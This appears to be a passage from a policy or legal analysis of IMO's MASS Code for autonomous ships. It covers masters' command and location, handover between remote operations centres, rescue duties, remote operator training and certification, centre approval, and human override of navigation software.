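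Germany's *Proposed Amendments to chapter 15 (Human Element) of the MASS Code* (2025) set out a new version of the chapter in March 2025. Germany drafted it with the Netherlands, Spain, the United Kingdom, the International Federation of Shipmasters' Associations (IFSMA), the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) and the Nautical Institute. The sponsors wanted their text to serve as the basis for further work. An IMO working group completed the chapter that autumn.

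The adopted text requires the master to be on board if even one person is on the ship, and the quality of the technology, including the data link, no longer affects this. Infomarine's *IMO reaches milestone with the adoption of first ever MASS Code* lists this provision among those the Committee reaffirmed in May 2026. IMO's own report of the session records that the working group reaffirmed two neighbouring provisions, on watchkeeping standards, but does not mention this one, so it is hard to tell whether any delegation still contested the rule by then.

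The rule settles the 2024 disagreement in favour of the more cautious delegations. A failed link can no longer cut a crew off from its master, so nobody has to decide which engineer should take over.

### The master's duties, and which of them others may perform

The master's most concrete duty concerns the voyage plan, which sets out the ship's route from berth to berth and the hazards along it. An autonomous navigation system should not be able to use a plan, or any change to one, until the master has approved it and verified that it is correct. If the system draws up the plan itself, it should present it in a form the master can approve. The same applies to systems for remote navigation.

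While the ship is under way, the navigation system follows the route within predefined limits and should alert the master if conditions require a departure from the plan. A separate provision covers avoiding other ships and does not require the master's approval. The system could therefore turn away from a fishing boat on its own, but it would need the master's approval to take a different strait because of a storm.

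The Code also preserves the master's "overriding authority" over safety, but in weaker words than the ISM Code. IMO lists "maintenance of the principle" among the matters a company should consider when it writes procedures for the safety and well-being of its personnel. The ISM Code still applies, so the weaker wording does not reduce the master's authority.

The Code permits a separate management company to run the ROC. This could still leave a gap in the master's authority, because the operators there may work for a different employer. The Code calls for clear lines of authority between onboard crew and remote operators, but no provision states that another company's staff must follow the master's orders. The owner would be wise to include that obligation in the contract with the management company.

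Delegation is the least developed part of the subject. The joint working group had asked for the secretariat's list of treaty provisions on the master so it could identify which duties a master could delegate. The Committee chose to leave separate provisions on delegation out of the Code for now, so nobody has yet sorted the list. The only guidance so far is the group's general principle that a master may delegate tasks but not command.

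That principle is enough for routine work, such as keeping the watch. It is less clear whether it covers approving a voyage plan, because the Code assigns that task specifically to the master. If a watch officer at a ROC wants to change the route while the master is asleep, the safest reading is that the officer must call the master, as a prudent officer would on a conventional ship. A company that finds this impractical could have masters work shifts at the ROC so that one is always awake.

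The master may also answer for work done by software under an arrangement that other people designed and that he or she cannot alter. On a conventional ship, the master decides day by day what to leave to the officers and when to use the autopilot. On a MASS, the owner and the Administration settle much of this before the ship sails, in documents that allocate each function to people or to software. The master can switch between approved modes of operation under the agreed procedures, but a new division of work would change the Concept of Operations, and the owner would then have to repeat the affected part of the risk assessment. The master's power to intervene therefore matters more than it does on a conventional ship.

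### Helping people in distress

Under article 98 of UNCLOS, flag States must require masters to assist anyone in danger of being lost at sea, and to go with all possible speed to people in distress as far as can reasonably be expected. After a collision, the master must help the other ship, its crew and its passengers. Regulation 33 of SOLAS chapter V places a similar duty directly on the master of any ship in a position to help. A master who cannot go, or who considers it unreasonable or unnecessary, must record the reason in the logbook.

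Chapter 21 of the Code leaves the duty to assist people in distress with the master, wherever the master is. The ship and its remote operations centre (ROC) should have a ship-specific plan for doing so. People should be able to use the rescue equipment safely whether or not there is a crew on board. People rescued need safe accommodation on the ship until they reach a place of safety, along with information and a way to communicate with a ROC.

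When a ship has no crew or passengers on board, the UNCLOS exception for serious danger can apply only to danger to the ship itself. A remote master therefore has less reason to refuse to help because of the risk, but more reason to claim to be unable to help, since nobody on board can climb down a net to fetch an exhausted swimmer or treat someone for hypothermia. The ship could still relay a distress call, stand by with its lights on, or shelter a liferaft from the wind.

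The duty depends partly on what the ship can do, so an owner who builds a less capable ship lightens the master's duty. The International Maritime Rescue Federation (IMRF), which represents rescue organisations, raised this problem during the drafting. In *IMO Maritime Safety Committee convenes for 110th session at IMO headquarters*, it reported that it had intervened several times in the working group to protect search and rescue as a requirement for all MASS. It remained concerned that some IMO members might regard a ship with nobody on board as unable to help, or able to give only limited help.

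IMO partly addressed this concern. According to the trade news site Marine Link, a key decision of the June 2025 session was that ships without a crew should be capable of assisting people in distress. But the rescue chapter is in part III of the Code, and an Administration may agree to waive chapters of that part, depending on the ship's functions and Concept of Operations. A waiver would not release the master from SOLAS or from national law based on UNCLOS, so it could leave the master with a duty to rescue but no equipment that works without a crew. The IMRF's concern is therefore still justified, and IMO could address it in the binding Code by not allowing Administrations to waive the rescue chapter.

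### A technician, a pilot, a stowaway and a survivor

The on-board rule is easy to apply to a crew and much harder to apply to anyone else. It refers to "crew or persons", which, read literally, covers everyone on the ship. The Code has a term, "third parties", for people who deal with the ship without taking part in its operation, such as pilots, people on board for maintenance and persons in distress, but the rule does not use this term to exempt them.

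The rule could be read more narrowly because it appears in a list of principles for safe manning, which is about deciding in advance whom a ship needs. "Persons" would then mean people the owner plans to have on board, and people who arrive unexpectedly would not trigger the rule. The word would still have a purpose, since SOLAS allows a cargo ship to carry up to twelve passengers.

Even the narrower reading covers a technician whom the company sends to repair a radar. A second person should ideally be there too, because a technician alone on a ship could be injured with nobody near enough to help. The Code deals separately with some of the dangers. An operator ashore should not be able to start machinery that someone on board is servicing, and people should be able to isolate the fire-extinguishing systems before they enter a compartment.

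Sending a master as well adds a risk, because the master may have to climb the ship's side from a small boat. The precaution seems worthwhile for a repair lasting several days, but for an hour's work at anchor, the climb could well be more dangerous than leaving the technician alone on board. The rule also makes no exception for a ship in port, so on a literal reading the master would have to board whenever dockers secured containers or an inspector came aboard.

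Pilots, who advise masters in local waters, also count as people planned to be on board. If a port requires a pilot to board, a master must board too, most conveniently from the same boat. Compulsory pilotage therefore largely rules out arriving with no one on board and the master in command remotely. The company could avoid this by having the pilot work from the ROC, if the port State's pilotage law allowed it.

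Nobody knows that the rule applies to a ship with a stowaway until someone discovers the person. The Code calls for means of detecting intruders, so a remote master might learn of the stowaway in mid-ocean, a week from port. On the literal reading, the ship has not complied with the Code since departure, and the company has to fly or ferry a master out. On the narrower reading, the master may stay ashore but remains responsible for a person who may have no food or water. Either way, the best course would usually be to head for the nearest suitable port, and a careful Administration would ask to see a contingency plan for this before approving the ship.

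The Code's provisions for rescued people conflict with its on-board rule, if that rule is read literally. Chapter 21 provides for survivors on a ship without a crew, who communicate with a ROC. Under the literal rule, they could not be on the ship without a master on board. A remote master who carried out a rescue as UNCLOS and SOLAS require would therefore depart from the Code as soon as the first survivor came aboard.

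IMO cannot have intended that. Under article IV of SOLAS, people whom the master is obliged to carry do not count in determining which of the convention's provisions apply to a ship. That article does not govern a voluntary code, but the same reasoning fits. The specific provisions on survivors should also prevail over a general principle of manning. The narrower reading is therefore better for survivors and stowaways. For pilots and technicians, the wording is too plain to allow that reading, and IMO would have to write an exception, perhaps for short visits under safeguards that the Administration has approved.

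### Can one master command several ships?

In 2023, the joint working group accepted the principle of one master for several ships and left the conditions for IMO's committees to consider, according to IMO's *Joint MSC-LEG-FAL Working Group on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS-JWG) 2nd session*. The adopted Code contains neither the principle nor any conditions. Under the Code, each ship should have only one master at a time, which does not stop the same person from being master of another ship.

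Other provisions show that IMO expected ROCs to operate several ships. Such a ROC should have a separate minimum safe manning document for each ship and a common plan for watchkeeping and other tasks. (The Code calls this a "MASS ROC Master Plan", but "Master" here does not refer to the ship's master.) Screens that show alerts from several ships should sort them by ship. The Code also notes, as an example, that adding a second MASS to a ROC approved to control one may require a review of the assumptions behind the approval.

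In its *Comments of substance on document MSC 111/5/6* (2026), IACS went further, anticipating that a single workstation could connect to several ships under certain conditions, and asked IMO to allow for this in the ROC's certificate. The adopted form has room for only one ship's particulars, and a ROC needs a certificate for each ship it operates. These are paperwork requirements and do not prevent one workstation, or one master, from serving several ships.

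Under the on-board rule, a master could normally command several ships from a ROC only while no one was on board any of them. When an emergency alarm sounds, "dedicated human operators, including the master" should be able to take control until the emergency is over. A master dealing with a fire on one ship cannot give proper attention to the others, so a second master would have to be ready to take them over. Under the Code, an incoming master should also have enough time to get to know the situation, which an emergency may not allow.

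Because a ROC need not be on land, it also seems possible for a master on a crewed ship to command a convoy of following ships with no one on board, if the Administration certified the leading ship as a ROC for the others. The Code does not address any of these arrangements, so the decision is left to the flag State. Until IMO agrees on the conditions it promised in 2023 to consider, an Administration that approves one master for several ships should at least require a named substitute for each ship.

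### One voyage with four masters

A hypothetical voyage shows how the rules on location and transfer work together. A small container ship leaves port with a crew, crosses open water with no one aboard, and takes on a new crew before arrival. A northern ROC operates it for the first half of the crossing and a southern ROC for the second.

| Stage | Master | Navigation controlled from | People on board |
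|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving port | Captain Aas, on board | Bridge | Aas, three crew and a pilot |
| First half of crossing | Captain Berg, northern ROC | Northern ROC | None |
| Second half of crossing | Captain Costa, southern ROC | Southern ROC | None |
| Entering port | Captain Dunn, on board | Bridge | Dunn, three crew and a pilot |

Command and control can pass at different times, because the Code treats them separately. When command passes, the incoming master should have enough time, resources and procedures to establish situational awareness and become fully familiar with the ship and the ROC. The provisions on control concern the equipment. Only one place should exercise control at a time, the ROC and the ship should both show clearly where control lies, and control should not be lost during the transfer.

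**From the ship to the northern ROC.** Captain Aas approves the voyage plan and takes the ship out. Once it is clear of the harbour, the northern ROC takes control of navigation while Aas is still on board and in command. Aas can watch the ROC steer for half an hour and take control back if anything is wrong. Berg uses that time to study the traffic, the weather and the defect list. The pilot and the three crew members then climb down into a boat, followed by Aas.

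The Code's wording leaves a small gap at this point. If Aas hands over command before leaving, the master is ashore while one person, Aas, is still on board. If Aas hands it over from the boat, the ship briefly has a master who is neither on board nor at a ROC, the only two locations the Code mentions. This is unlikely to harm anyone, but after a collision in those few minutes, lawyers would want to know who was in command. A sensible procedure would set the moment of handover, for example when Aas steps off the ladder, and have both captains log it.

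**From the northern to the southern ROC.** Hours later, Costa prepares to take over. The southern ROC must already be on the list of approved centres attached to the ship's certificate, and it needs its own certificate and manning document for this ship. The voyage plan should be accessible there. The Code does not require Costa to approve the plan again, but Costa has good reason to check it, being answerable for what happens after taking over. Berg may keep command after the southern ROC takes control. Berg would then have to intervene through the southern operators or take control back, and the procedures should state which.

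A power cut at the northern ROC would leave no time for a planned handover. The Code calls for safe transfer of operation during a failure or an emergency, so the southern ROC should be able to take control. Command is harder to transfer quickly, because Costa should not assume it before becoming familiar with the situation, and Berg may have no working screen or telephone. The ship needs a responsible master at every moment, but the Code has no provisions on delegation and so designates no deputy. The company could reduce the risk by keeping Costa briefed throughout the crossing.

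The provision on command covers transfers to a ROC, within a ROC and between ROCs, but not from a ROC back to the ship. More general provisions partly fill this gap, since onboard crew should have ample time and sufficient information before they assume responsibility, and the provisions on control apply in both directions.

Dunn should understand the situation before taking command, but the on-board rule leaves little time for that, because the master should be on the ship as soon as anyone comes aboard. Having Dunn board first helps only a little, because Dunn then counts as a person on board while the master, Costa, is ashore. The best arrangement would be for Dunn to follow the approach from the port office or the pilot boat, board first, confirm the position with Costa and take command within minutes, before control passes to the bridge. An Administration would have to tolerate those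 minutes. In the binding Code, IMO could expressly permit people to be on board without the master for as long as a handover requires.

### What masters, unions, industry and States want

IFSMA, the international shipmasters' federation, has not rejected command from shore outright. Its notice on the adopted Code, *New International Framework to Regulate MASS* (2026), repeats IMO's message that the master keeps overall responsibility for the ship at all times, even when not on board. IFSMA had worked with the ITF and the Nautical Institute on the wording of the human element chapter during the negotiations.

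Elsayed more cautiously argues that nobody should compromise the safety of life at sea "even during the experimental stage". The on-board rule addresses much of that concern, because a crew cannot sail without its master on board. It offers less protection to people on other vessels near ships that have nobody on board.

The harder objection is that a master ashore answers for the ship but knows only what the sensors and data link supply, and cannot go below to smell smoke or look at a crack in the hull. Supporters can fairly reply that masters have always relied on what other people see, especially while asleep. But a master sleeping on board can reach the bridge in a minute or two to look in person, which is impossible from another country. The reply is much stronger for a short coastal voyage in good weather, with help nearby, than for an ocean crossing.

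Companies that develop autonomous ships would benefit from a looser rule. One view at the May 2026 session was that the Code should not create unintended regulatory barriers while technology and experience are still evolving. One Sea asked for barriers to the uptake of technology to be identified during the experience-building phase. The on-board rule is an obvious candidate, since it rules out a remotely commanded ship with a small maintenance crew. Developers can argue that if the link is reliable, a master on board adds the expense of a salary and a cabin but perhaps little safety. But the master on board matters most when the link fails, and there is little operational experience so far of how often that happens.

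States differ more over how cautious to be than over principle. Some delegations wanted the evidence-gathering to cover the competence that masters and remote operators need. IMO's record also includes the view that the roles and responsibilities of the master and the ROC required careful assessment, with attention to coastal, port and archipelagic States and to the countries that supply seafarers. A coastal State needs to know whom to call when a ship with no one aboard drifts towards its shore, while a State that supplies seafarers may see masters' jobs move to ROCs in other countries.

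## Who may operate a ship from shore, and how is a remote centre approved?

A master who commands from a remote operations centre (ROC) relies on the centre's other operators and its equipment. Under the MASS Code, remote operators must be at least as qualified as STCW requires for the same work on board, and must also be trained in remote operation and in the particular ship. The flag State issues the centre a separate certificate for each ship it operates.

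### What operators must know

In the Code, IMO uses STCW as the minimum at every level of responsibility. An operator who keeps a navigational watch should be at least as well qualified as a watch officer at sea, and one who does a chief engineer's work should be at least as qualified as a chief engineer. Operators also need training in remote operation and in the systems of the centre and the ship, and an assessment of their knowledge and proficiency. Each time they are assigned to a new ship, even one similar to their last, they should become familiar with its equipment, procedures and emergency duties.

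The Code requires a level of qualification but does not name a certificate. An STCW certificate is the obvious proof, but a flag State could perhaps accept a naval officer who showed the same competence. Another provision says only that the Administration "may" consider STCW standards for roles in an ROC, which makes the minimum look optional. The stricter wording is the better guide because IMO uses it in two provisions specifically about remote operators.

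A company should not give remote operators a task that they cannot perform safely from the centre, or that the Administration has decided people must do on board. Any crew on board also needs training in the autonomous and remote systems, and should practise emergencies and system failures with the operators. The SOLAS rules on a common working language extend to the centre, so that an engineer on board and an operator ashore can understand each other when something goes wrong.

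The Code has no syllabus, course length or examination for remote operators. One flag State could accept a two-week course and another insist on six months. The Committee knew that it was leaving this open. In May 2026, according to IMO, it agreed to proceed in three steps:

1. Put high-level provisions on training, certification and watchkeeping in the voluntary Code.
2. Develop guidance during the experience-building phase.
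3. Write mandatory standards later, in an appropriate IMO instrument.

Only the first step is complete. The Committee assigned the work to its sub-committee on training and watchkeeping and five other sub-committees, but had no time to prepare specific requests for them and postponed that task until December 2026. It also deferred a Saudi Arabian proposal on how people and automation interact to the experience-building phase. Flag States that approve centres before the guidance exists have to set their own standards.

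In June 2025 the United Kingdom's Maritime and Coastguard Agency (MCA) published its *Remote Operator Training and Certification Pilot Framework* (2025), a voluntary scheme for operators who keep watches. Until then, according to the framework, the agency had judged operators' training when it approved a project's safety case, or when a training provider asked it to recognise a course. The pilot provides common course requirements, tables of competences and a training record book, and the agency plans to review it every year. MCA's *Remote Operator Roles and Functions Descriptor* (2025) covers navigation and vessel operations at operational and management levels, but has no role for engineers.

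Separate British guidance, the MCA's *MGN 703*, covers small vessels with nobody on board that fall under the national workboat code. The owner or operator decides which qualifications the remote operators need, using the guidance as a reference. That may be adequate for a small survey boat close to shore, but it would be weak for a cargo ship on an international voyage, because the company that pays for the training would also decide how much was necessary.

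### Keeping a watch from shore

Remote operators may keep a whole watch from the ROC or share it with a crew on board. The company should have enough qualified operators to cover every watch planned for the centre. Before taking over a watch, an operator should have time to understand the situation and should know the ship and the centre well. The Code also calls for watch duties designed to keep people attentive, which is important because an operator may look at an empty sea on a screen for hours.

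Fatigue is also a risk ashore. When an Administration sets the level of manning, it should provide for sufficient rest, taking into account STCW's provisions, which require at least 10 hours of rest for watchkeepers in any 24 hours and 77 hours in any seven days. An operator who goes home after a shift should find it easier to rest than an officer in a noisy cabin, but may arrive at work tired from a long commute or a night with a sick child. The company should therefore check that operators are fit for duty as well as counting the hours between shifts.

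The most disputed provision on watches lets an Administration treat an ROC as an extension of the bridge or the machinery space. The Code says this is to ensure that STCW's watchkeeping provisions "may also apply to remote operators". STCW contains detailed rules on matters such as handing over a watch and calling the master, which might otherwise not apply to an operator ashore. The provision can therefore be read as binding operators to these rules rather than exempting them.

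That reason does not fully explain the provision. The preceding paragraph of the Code already lets an Administration consider STCW's training and watchkeeping standards for roles in an ROC, so it could require operators to follow the handover rules without treating their office as if it were next to the bridge. The designation adds a way around STCW's rule on physical presence, which a voluntary code cannot change.

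IMO ended its review of existing treaties without analysing how STCW's chapter on watchkeeping applied to autonomous ships. According to IMO's *Report of the MASS Working Group* (2021), the group recognised that this might be seen as a gap, particularly for the officer on watch on the bridge. Five years later, the delegation that thought States had too little experience of ROCs wanted them to assess the question during the experience-building phase, but the Committee's working group reaffirmed the provision.

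The delegation had the better case for gathering experience before making the designation. A State can gather that experience without the designation by keeping a qualified officer on the bridge while the centre steers, then comparing how well the officer and the centre each detect and handle traffic. The adopted wording at least leaves the choice to each Administration, so a cautious one can still gather experience first.

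### Which seafaring skills are still needed

Some research supports the idea that a remote operator should first be a seafarer. In *Identification of Competences for MASS Operators in Remote Operation Centres*, a 2023 study for the European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA), Jung, Harre and colleagues examined the work on three kinds of ship: a container feeder sailing between Germany and Norway, a ferry on a one-hour crossing and a long-haul bulk carrier. They interviewed people in the industry, observed work on board, and divided the work into tasks from voyage planning to emergency response. They then compared the competences these tasks require with the tables in the STCW Code.

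Nearly all of the STCW competences proved necessary. For navigators, the clear exception was celestial navigation, finding a ship's position from the sun and stars. First aid and personal safety skills were also unnecessary if nobody was on board. Jung and colleagues proposed a 15-week basic course for people who already hold a watch officer's certificate, and a 15-week advanced course for those certified at management level. In-service training would add 15 weeks to the basic course and 8 to the advanced one.

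The finding supports the minimum in the Code, but it partly follows from the study's assumption that operators would be able to take over everything involved in sailing a ship from one port to another. Such operators need almost everything an officer knows. Operators at a centre that only monitors engines would need to know less. The evidence consists of expert judgement and observation on conventional ships, and the study did not test whether experienced officers control ships from shore better than other trained people do. Jung and colleagues offer the courses as proposals for further discussion.

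Their analysis of workload is more useful for deciding how many operators a centre needs. They separate monitoring from direct control, such as steering a ship to its berth, and conclude that one person cannot do both for different ships at the same time. For a ship with no crew, the smallest centre they consider has four people on duty: a fleet supervisor, a senior navigator, a senior engineer and a system administrator who looks after the computers and communications.

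Timetables can raise that number sharply. In one example, four ferries berth at the same time, so the centre needs four senior navigators to bring them in, a fifth in reserve, and two people to monitor the ships. With two senior engineers, a supervisor and a system administrator, up to eleven people would be on duty for four ships. The Code does not cover ferries that carry passengers, but the same staffing calculation applies to small cargo ships on tight schedules. In a second example, at most two of six container feeders berth at once. The study assigns one person to direct control in that case, which is hard to reconcile with its reasoning about the ferries.

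Jung and colleagues describe another test, from the European research project AUTOSHIP. It compares how long a system can safely wait for a response with how long an operator needs to reach the desk, understand the situation and be ready to act. A slowly overheating engine might allow 20 minutes, while a ship that begins to swing because it is too close to the bank of a channel might allow less than one. An Administration could use this comparison to decide when an operator may be on call and when one must be at the desk. It is a better guide than a fixed number of ships per operator, because the same ship needs far more attention in a channel than in open water.

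STCW's tables also do not cover looking after several ships, since an officer at sea has only one. One module in EMSA's course outline teaches navigators to keep a monitoring watch over a fleet. JSTRA, a Japanese research association for ship technology, lists three abilities for monitoring several vessels: understanding each one's situation, setting priorities among them, and handing responsibility to another officer ashore when several exceed their design limits. It suggests simulator exercises to develop the necessary judgement. Some of its requirements assume a crew on board, because they cover the period from the first sign of trouble until two crew members reach the bridge. Operators of uncrewed ships would have to handle the trouble for longer.

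Jung and colleagues put a fleet supervisor in charge of uncrewed ships instead of a master. The supervisor would have qualifications like a master's, but they avoided that title because one supervisor could be responsible for several ships. A company that copied this structure today would depart from the Code, which requires a master for every ship. To follow the Code, it could appoint the supervisor as master of each ship, if the flag States agreed, or employ masters alongside the supervisor and state clearly who gives orders to whom.

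### How a flag State approves a centre

Approval covers the ship and the centre together and starts with the Concept of Operations. The applicant submits a preliminary design and a risk assessment, and the Administration decides whether to approve the design in principle. Testing begins with individual systems, usually in simulation, and then moves to the whole ship. Simulation should not replace full-scale tests. The last steps are final approval and operation, though stages may overlap. One of the documents shows which tasks are done by people and which by software in normal, abnormal and emergency conditions. It should be detailed enough for the Administration to evaluate the operators' expected workload, and it informs the decision on manning.

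After a successful initial survey, the Administration or an authorised classification society issues an ROC certificate for the ship. An attached record lists any restrictions on the centre, such as the number of control stations, and the data connection quality that the Administration has accepted. A copy of the ship's own MASS certificate and record should accompany the ROC certificate. Surveyors return for annual, intermediate and renewal surveys, and for an additional survey after a serious failure, a major software change or a change to the Concept of Operations.

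Surveyors should confirm that the remote centre has secure premises, enough qualified staff, and tamper-proof data storage comparable to a ship's voyage data recorder. Neither a breakdown at the centre nor its recovery should endanger the ship. Operators should be able to see the state of the connection, which systems they control and from where, and whether the ship has left its Operational Envelope, the limits within which it can run safely. They should also be able to make every decision that safe remote operation requires, including how to support a crew that has to abandon ship.

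Like the rescue chapter, these provisions are in part III of the Code, so an Administration may agree to waive them. However, the printed text of the ROC certificate states that the centre complied with the chapters on connectivity and remote operations, so an Administration that waived either one would have to alter the form or certify something untrue. The other chapters have boxes to tick where they apply.

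A ship and its remote centre may start operating under provisional certificates while full-scale tests continue. The individual systems must already have passed their tests, and the Administration limits the period and area of testing. According to IMO, it was unclear during the May 2026 session whether the flag State or the coastal State should issue these certificates. The adopted text gives the task to the Administration, which means the flag State, but does not oblige a coastal State to accept the trial.

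**Safety management.** Under the ISM Code, every shipping company already needs a safety management system, a set of written procedures that auditors check. Normally, the ship's company extends its system to cover the remote centre. The company should consider, among other things, the emotional pressure and particular strains on the people involved. If a separate company runs the centre, it may use its own system, but it then needs a document of compliance and a management certificate for each centre.

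The separate company's system supplements the ship's. According to the Code, the ROC certificate should clearly establish the relationship between the two. The adopted form has space for the ROC company's name and address, but neither the form nor the attached record has a place to describe that relationship. Until IMO corrects the form, an Administration should ask for a written agreement that covers, for example, which company investigates a near miss and whose procedures apply if they conflict.

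**Security.** The centre comes under the ISPS Code, IMO's security code for ships and ports. Operators who take over a crew's responsibilities should take part in security training and drills, and the ship's security plan should describe their role. Because an intruder in the centre might be able to steer a ship, it should be possible to cut off a compromised centre by separate means, and to reconnect it only after someone has verified that it is secure.

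### Five ships, three flags and one centre

A hypothetical example shows how much of this work multiplies. One remote centre operates five small cargo ships with nobody on board. *Alder* and *Birch* fly the flag of State A, *Cedar* and *Elm* that of State B, and *Fir* that of State C.

| Document | Number | Who issues or approves it |
|---|---|---|
| MASS Safety Certificate | 5, one per ship | A issues two, B two, C one |
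| ROC certificate | 5, one per ship | A issues two, B two, C one |
| Minimum safe manning document for the ship | 5, one per ship | A issues two, B two, C one |
| Minimum safe manning document for the centre | 5, one per ship | A issues two, B two, C one |
| Plan for watchkeeping and other tasks at the centre | 1 | A, B and C all approve it |

The survey dates for each ship's ROC certificate should match those of that ship's SOLAS certificates. The centre could therefore have five annual surveys on five dates, each covering much the same room. The company can reduce the burden, since annual surveys normally have a window of three months on either side of the due date, and all three States may authorise the same classification society. It cannot merge the certificates, because each covers the connection between the centre and one particular ship.

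The watchkeeping plan probably has the largest effect on the company's costs. Suppose each of the centre's five manning documents requires one qualified navigator on watch. If the documents apply separately, five navigators must be on duty at all times. The company might instead propose that two navigators share the five ships, with a third on call. Filling one post around the clock takes four people working 42 hours a week, before allowing for leave and sickness, so five posts require twenty navigators and two require eight.

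The Code sets no maximum number of ships per operator, so the limit depends on the three Administrations. They should consider normal running, degraded systems, fallback states and emergencies. Experiments on how many ships one person can supervise are therefore relevant to their decision. If State C insists on a dedicated navigator for *Fir*, the company must fill three posts and find twelve navigators. The Code has no procedure for resolving a disagreement, and because all five ships share one plan, State C could hold up an arrangement that A and B accept.

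The equipment has to support whatever division of work they approve. If *Cedar* and *Fir* both develop problems, the navigator watching them should be able to pass the handling of *Fir*'s alerts to another desk. The system should classify any abnormal condition that affects more than one ship, such as a power failure at the centre, as an alarm, which means it needs immediate attention.

Now the company wants to add a sixth ship, *Hazel*, under the flag of State A. *Hazel* needs its own certificates and manning documents, and surveyors must test its connection to the centre. The watchkeeping plan also changes, so B and C presumably have to approve it again. *Hazel* does not fly their flags, but it still concerns them because a navigator who is busy with *Hazel* has less time for *Elm*.

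The earlier approvals may also need to be reviewed. The Code's example of adding a second ship also applies to adding a sixth, so the company may have to repeat part of the risk assessment. The original assessment may have assumed that no more than two ships would enter port at once, that a spare desk would always be free, or that the data link could carry video from five ships. Adding *Hazel* could make any of these assumptions false. Each Administration decides how much work to require, so a company that expects to grow would benefit from seeking approval for its largest planned fleet from the start.

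If State A withdraws the ROC certificate for *Alder*, it should review *Alder*'s own certificate and the ROC certificate that it issued for *Birch*. The Code does not recommend that A inform B and C, or that they review their own certificates. If A acted because the centre was short of qualified staff, *Cedar*, *Elm* and *Fir* could continue to sail under the control of the same understaffed centre. In the binding Code, IMO could require an Administration that withdraws a certificate to notify every other flag State that has certified the centre.

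The three States may also ask for different evidence of the same thing. In October 2026, Liam Talbot, who co-chairs a group on autonomous ships at the Institute of Marine Engineering, Science and Technology (IMarEST), warned in its *From MASS Code to Maritime Practice* that the sector could fragment if every operator, supplier, classification society and regulator translates the Code into its own framework. He proposes a common interpretation that links each requirement to the evidence needed and to whoever must supply or accept it. For a centre operating ships under several flags, that would save repeated work and make it easier to see why one Administration had refused what another accepted.

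### Are remote operators seafarers?

The Code separates "onboard crew", who are physically on the ship, from "remote operators", but does not say whether remote operators are seafarers. Their status affects their rights at work, because the Maritime Labour Convention of 2006, a treaty of the International Labour Organization (ILO), guarantees seafarers such things as a written employment agreement, minimum rest, medical care and passage home. The Convention defines a seafarer as a person who is "employed or engaged or works in any capacity on board a ship".

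An operator who never boards the ship does not fit that definition in its ordinary meaning. The definition could cover such an operator if "on board" applied only to "works", but it might then cover a booking clerk too. In cases of doubt, the Convention requires the national authority to decide after consulting shipowners' and seafarers' organisations. The ILO's guidance for such cases, *Resolution concerning information on occupational groups* (2006), does not easily extend to remote operators either, because it deals with people who spend periods working on board. Its criteria include how long they stay and where they mainly work. The United Kingdom revised its guidance on the term "seafarer" in June 2025, in MCA's *MGN 471 (M) Amendment 2* (2025), but the change it announced concerned special purpose ships.

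Most remote operators are therefore probably shore workers under the Convention as it stands. Many would lose little, since someone who sleeps at home needs neither a cabin nor passage home, and ordinary employment law applies. Protection could be weaker in a country with weak labour law, or for an operator who alternates between the ship and the centre. That operator would be a seafarer for part of the year, and the employer would have to track rest and social security under two sets of rules. Governments could extend selected protections, such as limits on working hours, to all remote operators without classifying them as seafarers.

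Officers must renew their STCW certificates every five years, usually by showing that they have recently served at sea. The Code lets an Administration accept work in an ROC as equivalent for renewal. This is a modest step, because STCW already allows other equivalent work to count. But an officer could spend ten years ashore, keep a valid certificate and then return to the bridge of a conventional ship. An Administration could prevent that by limiting the renewed certificate to remote work or by requiring a refresher period on board.

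The concession applies only to renewal, so a trainee cannot count time in an ROC towards a first certificate, for which STCW normally requires at least a year at sea. In the British pilot, the MCA's training record book has columns for the vessel, its location, the centre's location and the period of service, which a government could check if it wanted to give credit for remote work. Until States give such credit, every operator with an STCW certificate must first have served on a crewed ship. If ships without crews became common, there would be fewer training places on crewed ships, and the supply of qualified operators would eventually shrink. IMO will have to address this problem when it writes the mandatory standards, perhaps by combining a shorter period at sea with simulator training and supervised remote watches.

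The same dependence on certificates is relevant to the Cook Islands' concern about seafarers' jobs. The Code offers some reassurance, since companies cannot staff a centre with cheaper workers who have no maritime competence. But it mostly protects officers' jobs. Jung and colleagues left ratings, the crew members below officer rank, out of their study, and none of the roles they propose for a centre corresponds to a deckhand's. A deckhand would need years of further education to qualify for any of those roles, and might have no right to work in the country where the centre is located.

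The Code has no provisions on retraining or a just transition, and its manning chapter covers how many people a ship needs for safety but doesn't address job losses. Those losses are not imminent, because so few crewless ships are in service. But countries that supply many of the world's seafarers should plan before the mandatory standards fix who may qualify as a remote operator. A path from deck work to remote operation, with credit for experience at sea, would help those seafarers more than a general promise that people will remain involved.

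## How must people be able to intervene, and what happens when the link fails?

Even a qualified operator in an approved centre can help a ship only if they can see what its systems are doing and change it when necessary. Under the MASS Code, the people who run a ship should be able to understand its systems, check their decisions and override them. If the ship can no longer operate within its limits, for example because the data link has failed, it should enter a fallback state defined by its designers, such as holding position. A good fallback state can keep a crewless ship reasonably safe for a time, but it does not give a master ashore any control.

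### Understanding, checking and overriding

IMO has one set of oversight rules for people and another for software. All onboard crew and remote operators responsible for managing the ship's operations should be able to interpret what the systems report, supervise the systems, verify their decisions "as appropriate", and intervene or override if required. The software should give them the means to do so.

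When the navigation software turns a ship to avoid a fishing boat, the operator should receive accurate, timely and unambiguous information. The operator should also be able to check at any time how well the system is working. If the operator orders a different turn, the software should give feedback, ideally showing that the rudder has moved and not just that the centre has sent a message.

"As appropriate" leaves open whether people should verify a decision before or after the system acts on it. Approving every decision in advance would defeat the purpose of an autonomous function, so most checks will have to come later. A later check is useful only while there is still time to reverse the decision. For example, an operator can correct a bad turn when the other vessel is three miles away, but probably not at 300 metres.

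The Code also calls for software to be "transparent and explainable" in all its decision-making. That is difficult for image-recognition software trained on examples, because even its developers may not know exactly why it mistook a buoy for a boat. An Administration could reasonably accept a display of the objects the system has detected, their predicted tracks and the planned manoeuvre. An operator deciding whether to step in needs that information more than an explanation of how the software works internally.

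Under the Code, crew and operators should have "ample time and sufficient information" to establish situational awareness before they take responsibility. The Code defines situational awareness as perceiving the surroundings and the state of the ship's systems, understanding what they mean and predicting what will happen next. It does not define "ample time" in seconds or minutes.

### Taking over the navigation

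Under a separate rule for navigation, people should be able to override an autonomous or remote navigation system from any location where they can control navigation. The override should be simple to operate and independent of the system it controls, and it should give control immediately. Because the rule covers remote systems, an officer on a bridge with working controls should be able to take control back from the ROC.

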